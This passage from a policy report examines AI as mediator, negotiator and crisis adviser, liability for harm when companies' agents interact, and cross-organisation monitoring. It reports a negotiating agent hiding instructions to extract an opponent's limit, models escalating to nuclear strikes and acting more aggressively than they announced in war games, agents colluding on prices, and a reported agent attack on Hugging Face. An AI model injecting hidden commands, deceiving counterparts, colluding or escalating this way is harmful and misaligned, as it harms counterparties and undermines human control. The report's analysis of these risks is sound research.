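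Even on a well-staffed line, officials have little time to read a technical report in another language, judge whether it is true and draft a reply. They will be tempted to ask an AI system for help with all three, much as the analyst in Hawaii did with the cargo ship.

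## AI as mediator, negotiator and crisis adviser

Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, told a Moscow conference in November 2026 that he uses AI to analyse drafts of a peace agreement with Ukraine. According to 24 Kanal's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди з Україною* (2026), he asks how a draft could better reflect Russia's position and argue for it more strongly. He didn't say which model he uses.

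AI could take a larger part in diplomacy by mediating between two governments, bargaining for one of them, or advising a leader during a crisis. Researchers have tested all three roles, though mostly through mediation among members of the public, bargaining over household goods, and simulated crises. Their results help show which norms for diplomatic AI would be worth having.

### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

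Google DeepMind researchers presented an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine in 2024, naming it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. It helps a small group agree on a statement about a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question:

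1. Each member writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate statements, for example 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule selects the best ones from these predictions.
4. The members rank the selected drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
5. The system drafts and selects revised statements in light of the critiques, and the members vote again.

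The voting rule affects which statement wins. Suppose two members want to lower the voting age now, two want to keep it at 18, and the fifth wants to try a lower age in local elections first. The other four rank the trial second. If only first choices counted, the trial would come last. But under the Schulze method, which compares the options in pairs, the trial beats each alternative by three votes to two. Tessler and colleagues report that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the groups' approval of its statements.

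The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators, and their views often converged after the discussion. They preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time, according to Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground*. The system's speed may matter more than this modest lead, since it wrote in seconds what took people several minutes. It first weighted majority and minority opinions by their numbers, then gave minorities extra weight after processing the critiques.

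*Habermolt* (2026) points out that this approach still requires participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. People may not want this, since *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they already distrusted AI.

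Critics also question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant debate to aim at consensus. This matters less to diplomats, who do aim at agreement, but a system that selects statements likely to win approval will tend to favour vague wording that each side can read in its own way. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war, and governments still disagree about whether this meant all of them.

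### Mediation between two governments

The Habermas Machine's voting rule works poorly for two parties. If two governments rank three draft settlements in opposite orders, every comparison between drafts ends in a tie, so the compromise that both rank second has no advantage. A mediator could instead choose the draft that the less satisfied side likes most. The DeepMind team tried a rule of this kind in an earlier system, but it has to compare how strongly each side feels, so it rewards a government for exaggerating its objections.

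Governments also have more reason to mislead a mediator than members of the public do. In the bargaining example from the start of the report, A would accept as little as 45 out of 100 and B as little as 25. A mediator that knew both figures could propose a settlement without revealing either. But if A claims to need 60 and B claims to need 45, the mediator will conclude that no deal is possible.

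People who mediate real conflicts are approaching AI cautiously. OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026) announces an online course, run with the Conflux Center, on using AI in conflict resolution. The course is for staff of governments and organisations such as the United Nations, the African Union and the European Union. Miloš Strugar, a senior UN mediation adviser who co-founded the centre, says that resolving conflicts takes "superior human intelligence".

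### Searching more settlements

Lukas Finnveden suggests in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) that AI systems could find acceptable settlements in much more complex negotiations because they are cheaper and faster than people. People could still read the result, comment on it and decide whether to approve it.

A negotiation over ten issues with four possible outcomes each has 4<sup>10</sup> possible packages, or just over a million. Human negotiators might seriously discuss a few dozen. An AI system that knew both sides' priorities could score every package and find unexpected trades, such as fishing rights for a lower tariff. The negotiators would then compare only the best few.

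This would help most when a negotiation fails because it has too many parties or issues, and less with the causes of war that Fearon and Powell describe. If both sides lie about their priorities, a faster search will find the best package for the wrong priorities, and no package will help if neither side can be trusted to keep to it. Finnveden is also unsure what holds negotiations back and how much AI could help.

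Finnveden suggests, more speculatively, that AI could make it safer to explore concessions. A diplomat who shows interest in an unfavourable proposal may look weak. If an AI system shows interest instead, its government can later call the response an error. But this excuse works only if the other side knows that an AI system sent the message and believes that such systems often make mistakes. The other side would then also have less reason to trust the system's attractive offers.

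### Tone and hidden instructions in negotiation

Agents that bargain for one side have had much larger tests. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other agent over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair, in about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the tournament compares instructions and can't show whether a stronger model has an advantage.

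Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often. In the lease and job talks, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another, they also earned more overall. But when they reached a deal, they got less out of it than colder agents. Agents with more dominant instructions got more out of their deals but created less total value for the two sides. People chose their own instructions, so something else about the warm instructions may explain part of the difference.

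These results matter for conflict because a failed negotiation usually does much more harm between states than between a landlord and a tenant. An owner who judges an agent only by the terms of its completed deals would tend to choose a dominant one and overlook the failed negotiations in which a warmer agent might have reached a deal.

The agent that took the largest share for itself hid commands in its messages that made the opposing agent reveal its bargaining position, then pressed for terms close to that agent's limit. Other agents' ratings of the experience of dealing with it placed it in the bottom 4%. The best overall agent wrote a detailed analysis before each negotiation and protected it from its opponents. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for its own earnings, the total value created and its opponents' satisfaction.

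Hidden instructions would be far more serious in diplomacy. If B's agent in the earlier example could use them to make A's agent reveal that A would accept 45, B could demand 55 and expect to get it.

### Stronger models and losses that people miss

In December 2025 Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Its model Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system without asking the employees to approve anything. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later brought in the goods and exchanged them.

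Anthropic ran the market four times but carried out the trades from only one run, in which everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one run, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

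The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. But these trades were never carried out, and people might have looked more closely at real losses.

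Tone mattered less than it did in the tournament. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for this, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. The participants were colleagues trading cheap goods, so the result may not hold for people who have more at stake or who intend to exploit each other.

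### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases their arms races led them to use nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each leader announced an intention and then took an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

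At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and 76% of games escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. In the one exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went further than nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two resulted from a simulation feature that occasionally replaced a leader's action with a more extreme one.

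The models could give ground in eight ways, from a minor concession to complete surrender, but none did so in more than 300 turns, even when losing. After nuclear threats or strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, including a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effects of time pressure from those of the story.

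Later tests used single decisions instead of whole games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios for nuclear-armed states, with five options ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, with two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, at the low and high ends respectively. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose an actual strike most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

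Small risks add up over a long crisis, even though these figures seem much less alarming than Payne's. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions in total. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include at least one. Real decisions aren't independent, and Payne's models were still more aggressive than this. Even so, a model that seems restrained in single answers might not stay restrained throughout a crisis.

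### Whether war games predict real advice

The designs of these games may have encouraged dramatic play. Payne gave one leader an erratic, risk-taking character and, in some scenarios, told the attacker that the opportunity might not come again. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a more extreme prompt. It said that the models' leaders expected them to win, did not mention civilians, and described an opponent that couldn't retaliate, so launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched one in 93–100% of runs.

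Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. This supports the objection, since a president who asks for advice directly may get a very different response. The refusals are only partly reassuring, because an official could get around them by describing a real crisis as an exercise, as military planners often do.

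A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, cited by Jensen and colleagues, suggests otherwise. Language models and national security experts played the same war game about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Both were playing a game, so the format alone can't explain the difference. But the experts weren't leaders in a real crisis, and Payne's simulations had no human players for comparison.

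The models' inconsistent answers are a problem even if the games exaggerate their aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in a different order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts. In otherwise identical situations, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

Some models' decisions depended heavily on language. In Touchent's scenario where the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. In a follow-up test with the same English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when instructed to reason in English and 37% when instructed to reason in Japanese. Two governments could therefore ask the same model about the same crisis and get different advice because their officials work in different languages.

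### Norms that a government can adopt alone

The most widely accepted norm is that humans should approve the most serious decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Finnveden's proposal for AI-assisted negotiation also calls for human approval of settlements.

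Project Deal shows which mistakes human approval would catch. One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned, which the participant would have spotted at once. But people didn't notice that a weaker model was getting them worse prices, so asking them to approve each deal would probably not have helped. A foreign minister who has to approve a settlement chosen from a million packages would have a similar difficulty. Independent advisers would need enough time to compare the settlement with other possible packages, not just confirm that it looks reasonable.

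Human approval is even less of a safeguard when AI acts as an adviser, because a person already makes the decision. The risk is that the AI has left out or misjudged better options. A useful norm would be for the crisis team to ask the model the same question several times, with different wording and in more than one language, and to tell the leader how much the answers differed. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeated runs and varied questions to researchers who test models, and a crisis team could do the same within minutes. If the model recommends a blockade in three answers out of five and talks in the other two, the leader should know that its advice is inconsistent.

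Governments could also let their agents draft threats but require a human official to send them. In Payne's games, once a crisis had become serious, Claude often acted more aggressively than it had said it would, so its owner couldn't have relied on its statements to predict where it would stop. Nuclear threats and strikes also usually failed to make the other side back down, so a government that followed this norm might lose little.

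The rule would need to define a threat clearly, because negotiators often warn that they will walk away, and an agent that couldn't say this would bargain badly. A sensible rule would let an agent threaten to refuse a deal but not to cause harm. A signed mandate, like those shopping agents use, could record this limit, so the other side would know that the agent had no authority to threaten harm.

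Some governments will resist the rule because automation can make a threat more believable, as with the Soviet Dead Hand system. Payne cites experiments suggesting that this may be true of nuclear threats. Under the rule, a government that relies on such threats would lose some of its bargaining power.

### Norms that depend on the other side

Disclosing the use of AI takes little effort and could prevent some misunderstandings. A recipient who knows that an AI system wrote a message may ask for clarification of a strange demand before reacting. Disclosure is hard to verify, though, and private preparation like Dmitriev's would be almost impossible to detect. The norm is therefore most practical for messages between governments and for intelligence that supports the use of force, such as the report on the Chinese cargo ship.

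Governments should probably not have to disclose which model they use, because a rival that knew could practise against a copy and look for hidden instructions that work on it.

Giving both sides comparable models would address the price gap in Project Deal. A marketplace, for example, could offer every customer the same agent. Anthropic warns that people in real markets may not realise that a weaker agent is costing them money, and says that the legal framework for agents that trade on people's behalf doesn't exist yet. The norm is most realistic between states for smaller countries, which could buy the same commercial model as their larger neighbours. The leading AI powers are unlikely to share their best systems, and a country that negotiates with a rival's model has to trust that nobody has tampered with it.

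Equally capable models also don't guarantee peace. In Payne's simulations, two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed below nuclear use for all 40 turns. The games had different scenarios, so the models' dispositions may not explain all of the difference. Still, comparable strength mainly affects who gets the better terms and may do little to prevent a fight.

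Before trusting an AI mediator, each government would want to inspect the system, run its own copy and confirm that the two copies gave similar results. The Habermas Machine's separate voting step helps because the parties can agree on the voting rule in advance and check the count. They can't as easily check whether the model predicted their preferences fairly, or whether the other side hid instructions in its submission. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) recommends human oversight of the Habermas Machine even in public debates, to keep the process fair and deal with unexpected problems. For now, rival governments would probably accept at most a human mediator who uses AI to draft proposals and shows the drafts to both sides.

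A minimum delay before replying would give officials a chance to read an agent's draft. It could also make agents less cooperative, as short delays did in the experiment by Nishimoto and colleagues. A state under attack won't wait, and if the rule exempts self-defence, both sides may describe their next move as defensive.

Payne's results suggest a narrower rule against short ultimatums. GPT-5.2 was most dangerous when a deadline was about to make its defeat final, and slower replies would not have removed that deadline. Governments could agree to allow at least, say, 48 hours to answer any demand backed by a threat of force. People would then have time to consult each other and would feel less pressure to let an agent answer for them. A government that expects its rival to break the rule will still want an agent that can answer at once.

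## Liability when two companies' agents cause harm together

Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, could reduce conflict between two companies' AI agents before the agents interact, because a court can usually make either company pay. A company that expects to pay for the damage its agent does has a reason to test the agent, limit its powers and hesitate before letting it make threats.

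Liability also makes fighting more expensive. In the bargaining example at the start of the report, a fight over a prize of 100 cost each side 15, which left a bargaining range of 30. Suppose the fight would also cause 20 in damage to outsiders, which the two sides would normally ignore. If a court made each side pay half of that damage, each side's cost would rise to 25 and the bargaining range would widen to 50. Overconfidence or bluffing would then be less likely to prevent a settlement.

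### Who pays for the burst pipes

Suppose one company's agent runs the heating in a block of flats and another company's agent sells it electricity. On a freezing night, the agents haggle over the price. The seller's agent threatens to cut the supply, the heating agent refuses to pay more, and the heating goes off. Pipes burst in a tenant's flat and do €1,000 of damage.

Each company could have taken care, at a cost of €60, by testing its agent and programming it to keep the heating on during a dispute. Over a winter, the chance of this accident is 20% if neither company takes care, 12% if one does and 2% if both do. The expected damage is therefore €200, €120 or €20. Adding the cost of care gives a total of €200 if neither takes care, €180 if one does (120 + 60) and €140 if both do (20 + 120). The total is lowest when both take care, but each company looks only at its own bill:

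| Rule and choice | Other company careless | Other company careful |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, takes care | 60 + 60 = €120 | 60 + 10 = €70 |
| Equal split, takes no care | €100 | €60 |
| Only the careless pay, takes care | €60 | €60 |
| Only the careless pay, takes no care | €100 | €120 |

If the companies split any damage equally regardless of fault, each pays less by being careless, whatever the other does. For example, if the other company is careful, taking care costs a company €60 and cuts the expected damage by €100, but the company saves only its half, €50. So neither takes care, and each expects to pay €100, although each would expect to pay €70 if both were careful.

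If only careless companies pay damages, and split them when both were careless, taking care costs a company €60. Carelessness costs it €100 if the other company is also careless and €120 if not, so both take care. The tenant still bears an expected loss of €20, because pipes occasionally burst even when nobody is to blame. A court could cover this loss by making the companies share the damages when both were careful. Each would then expect to pay €70, still well below the €120 for being the only careless one.

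The rule also changes how much a threat is worth. Under an equal split, a seller's agent that cuts the power can count on the heating company to bear half the damage, which adds to the pressure on the heating company to give in. A company that must pay for all the damage its threat causes has less to gain from making it.

### The European directives

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (*Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December.) The directive counts software as a product, so a person harmed by a faulty AI agent can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The claimant has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires,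 and that the defect caused the damage.

When courts judge whether a product was defective, they must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. The developer of the heating agent would therefore struggle to argue that its product was not defective because it failed only when dealing with an electricity agent that would not concede.

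The tenant's main difficulty would be finding out what the two agents did. Once the tenant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose what they know. If a company does not, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the tenant shows that it is likely. The companies can try to rebut these presumptions.

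If both manufacturers are liable, the tenant can recover the full €1,000 from either, and neither can pay the tenant less because the other's agent contributed. The one that paid can then seek a share from the other under national law. In the example, equal shares would cause the same carelessness as the equal split, but shares based on fault would prevent it.

The directive leaves out much of the harm agents can do. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. If the pipes had burst in a bakery, the directive wouldn't cover its ruined ovens. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a disastrous trade. A company that runs somebody else's agent usually isn't liable under the directive unless it sells the agent under its own name or has substantially modified it. A manufacturer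 can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence may be fairly common when agents from different companies interact in ways no one has seen before.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 as a companion law, would have filled part of the gap. It covered fault-based claims, including those brought by businesses and those against companies that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims still depend on the laws of the 27 member states.

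*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users know they should check AI-generated information. A company whose agent misleads another company's agent might similarly struggle to argue that the other agent should have checked, though the German case concerned one company's statements to human readers.

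### Binding deals and missing defendants in American law

Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise stops courts from rejecting a contract merely because electronic agents formed it, provided that the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

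These laws make agents' promises more credible because courts can enforce them. But the laws were written for predictable programs, and attribution is harder when an agent misunderstands its instructions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would let consumers send agents to act for them on large online platforms. But the bill doesn't address when an agent can bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorized.

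The closest precedent for a bad bargain between two programs is a Singapore case. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to buy from a firm called B2C2 at roughly 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that Quoine had no right to do so. The buyers' mistake would have undone the contracts only if B2C2 had known about it. Since the programs had no knowledge of their own, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or intended when writing the code. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules but fits a language model poorly, because the model's developers may have had no particular deal in mind.

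Outsiders such as the tenant have no contract to rely on, so they usually have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether this test is adequate if agents can harm people despite reasonable care. In the heating example, a 2% chance of harm remains when both companies are careful.

Liability for hacking is hard to establish because the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, and when an agent acts on its own, there may be nobody who intended the hack. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human while "no one could be liable under current law". It's also unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it should pay. This uncertainty matters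 more because the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules.

Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute what caused the harm or argue that someone else was at fault.

Congress is considering several broader proposals, none of which had become law by October 2026. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would amend the hacking law to make operators liable for knowingly letting an agent cause reckless damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable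 care. If one developer had supplied both agents in the heating example, this rule would work well, because making both agents careful would cost the developer €120 and reduce the damage it expected to pay for by €180.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would create a federal duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws, possibly including California's.

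### RealPage and the landlords

The lawsuits over rent-setting software are the fullest example so far of American law being applied to harm done by software that acts for many competitors. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. The programs drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts.

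The US government sued RealPage in August 2024. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the case relied mainly on the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain competition. Because the government found those agreements in contracts that people had signed, it didn't have to decide whether software can conspire. Landlords had allegedly agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage and to use a product designed to align their prices. Rules called "guardrails" overrode the model's normal recommendations in ways that tended to push rents up. The government also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software.

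Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage's software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price cuts must match the limit on price rises. A monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage agreed to follow these terms while the court considered them. It faced no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025).

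Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022, and landlords did have to pay. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). About 40 companies settled, for an average of roughly $9 million each, and they deny any wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). Whether that deters anyone depends on how much the software added to rents, which the court didn't determine.

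Four years of litigation therefore produced compensation and new rules for RealPage, but no ruling that the software had broken the law. Such a ruling may not come soon, since a judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the District's own suit, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

State legislatures acted sooner. In October 2025 California amended its antitrust law to restrict shared pricing algorithms in every industry, and New York banned landlords from using such software to set rents. New York also barred third parties from performing a "coordinating function" for separate landlords (JD Supra, *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting*). RealPage challenged the New York law as a restriction on free speech. Connecticut's narrower law covers only software that uses competitors' nonpublic data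 (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

This leaves a large gap. Suppose two landlords use separate AI agents that read only public listings. Each agent learns that cutting its rent makes the other cut too, so both keep rents high. The landlords have no common supplier, share no secrets and have signed nothing, so a prosecutor would have no agreement to point to. The firms in the earlier Cournot experiment could divide their market in much the same way. Even when landlords share a supplier, the federal settlement lets the supplier's software use public data. One critic, Lee Hepner, told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

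The RealPage theory also helps little when agents conflict, because it imposes liability for unwelcome cooperation, and the two agents that let the pipes freeze had failed to agree on anything. The tenant would have to sue for negligence or product liability instead.

### Hidden causes and empty pockets

Courts may not be able to work out which agent caused the harm. The attack on Hugging Face shows how complicated the facts can be. An investigation by the evaluation group METR, cited by Davis Wright Tremaine, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. All of these agents were OpenAI's, but if two companies had been involved, each would have had a reason to blame the other's agents.

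But liability can encourage care even when the evidence is imperfect. Suppose a court can only sometimes tell who was careful, and splits the cost of the damage equally when it can't. In the heating example, taking care is still each company's best choice, whatever the other does, if the court can tell more than a third of the time. At exactly one third, a careful company dealing with a careless one pays €60 for care and has a two-thirds chance of paying €60 for damage. Its expected cost is €100, the same as if it had been careless too.

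The burden of proof makes a large difference. If the tenant gets nothing unless the court can establish fault, and the court succeeds less than 60% of the time, two careless companies would each expect to pay less than €60, so neither would gain by becoming careful. This is a good argument for presumptions like those in the European directive, and for logs of how each company tested and supervised its agent.

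A company also can't pay more than it has. If the heating company owns only €250, being careless costs it at most €50 on average (20% of €250), so it won't spend €60 on care. A large company can limit its liability in the same way by running its riskiest agents through a small subsidiary. Letting the victim collect everything from the richer of two defendants helps the victim and gives the richer company a reason to check its partners, but the poorer one still has little to lose. Criminal penalties might have more effect on its managers. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison under the bill he sponsored with Hawley.

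Compulsory insurance is a less drastic remedy. If the heating company had to insure against the full €1,000, and the electricity company was careful, an insurer would charge the heating company about €120 if it was careless and much less if it took care. This would give even a company with few assets a reason to take care. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company that can lose only €250 wouldn't choose to pay €120 for cover. The insurer must also be able to tell careful companies from careless ones, since charging them all the same would remove the reward for care.

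AI agents may also be hard to insure because one fault can cause many accidents at once. Suppose 10,000 blocks of flats each have a 2% chance of a €1,000 accident every winter. If the accidents are independent, an insurer can plan to pay about €200,000 a winter. If every block runs the same agent, and the accidents would all come from a faulty update that reaches them on one cold night, the insurer instead has a 2% chance each winter of a €10 million bill. The average cost is the same in both cases, but the €10 million bill could bankrupt the insurer. The European directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.

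Liability might also discourage useful agents. Suppose each company earns €65 from its agent, and its customers gain another €30 that they don't pay for. If careful companies still have to share the damage, the agent costs its owner €70, including precautions. The owner then withdraws it, even though it is worth €95 to the company and its customers combined. If only careless companies pay, the owner spends €60 on care and keeps the agent running, and the tenant bears the remaining risk. Lawmakers have to choose between compensating every victim and keeping such agents in use. The objection is weaker for agents that bring customers no extra benefit, because an agent worth €65 that costs €70 in precautions and damage should probably be withdrawn.

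### States, wars and failing courts

States are hard to sue. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's lawsuit accusing Ethiopia's government of infecting his computer with spyware. He relied on an exception to foreign states' immunity that covers only wrongs committed entirely within the United States, and part of this one had taken place abroad. The same reasoning would protect a government that released a hostile AI agent from its own territory. International law requires states to pay for harm they wrongfully cause, but no court can normally force them to appear, let alone to pay.

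Insurance also often excludes war. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and did roughly $10 billion of damage. The drug company Merck's insurers refused to cover its losses, citing an exclusion for acts of war. Merck won in a New Jersey appeals court in 2023, but by then Lloyd's of London had told the insurers in its market to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. Even the treaties on nuclear accidents, which make a plant's operator pay for damage without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance, make an exception for armed conflict.

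Liability between companies, like an automatic trading halt, doesn't depend on human mediation during an incident, because the companies decide beforehand how careful to be. But someone must be able to enforce a judgment afterwards, possibly years later, and a company in a fast takeoff may doubt that anyone will. In the heating example, a careless company expects to pay €120 if its partner is careful. If it thinks there is only a 40% chance that a court will still be able to collect when the case ends, the expected payment falls to €48, and letting the pipes freeze becomes cheaper than taking care to prevent it.

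## Monitoring and incident reporting for agents from different organisations

A court can't make the careless company pay unless somebody can show which company was careless. When two companies' agents cause harm together, each company may have a complete log of its own agent's actions and still be unable to explain the harm from that log. The cause may be a message that the two agents interpreted differently.

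Some harmful patterns don't appear in any single log. Suppose 50,000 households each have an agent that switches to the cheapest electricity supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and all 50,000 agents move to it at once. To cope with the demand, the supplier raises its price, and they all leave for the next one. Each household's log shows a few sensible switches. Only someone who could see many households' logs together would notice that the agents were destabilising the market.

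### From one organisation to the open internet

Alistair Reid and four colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the Australian government in August 2026. They reviewed research on language-model agents and consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. For each kind of failure, they identified the conditions that make it more likely, the measures that could prevent or limit it, and who could take those measures. The report covers a selection of risks and doesn't measure how often they occur.

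Monitoring is simplest when one organisation runs every agent, because it can log every action, give each running copy its own identifier, and shut them all down. Even then, the cause of a failure can be hard to find. In an experiment called AI Village, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The false belief spread partly through the file, so a log of messages alone would have missed part of the cause.

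When agents belong to several known organisations, no organisation can inspect or stop the others' agents, so many controls have to move into a contract or a shared platform. Reid and colleagues suggest common identities, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, a duty to report incidents to the other participants, and monitoring of the whole market for patterns such as synchronised price changes.

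On the open internet, nobody can require unknown parties to identify themselves or keep logs. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. An organisation can still restrict its own agents, treat all others as untrusted and support voluntary standards, but nobody has the authority to halt every agent involved in an incident.

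By mid-2026, most companies were not yet using agents that interacted with other organisations' agents. The companies Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents even across their own departments. Walmart used agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators were still human. Much of the analysis is therefore a forecast, though shared logs should be easier to introduce before companies depend on systems that lack them.

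### An incident reconstructed from two logs

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent and a computer supplier's sales agent deal through an online marketplace. On Monday the hospital's purchasing manager lets the purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. At 10:00 on Wednesday the manager cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent misses the change because it checked its limit only on Monday. Reid and colleagues also use this mistake as an example. At 10:02 the sales agent offers to "hold" twelve servers at $18,000, and the purchasing agent replies "confirmed". The purchasing agent treats the hold as a free reservation, but the sales agent treats the reply as an order.

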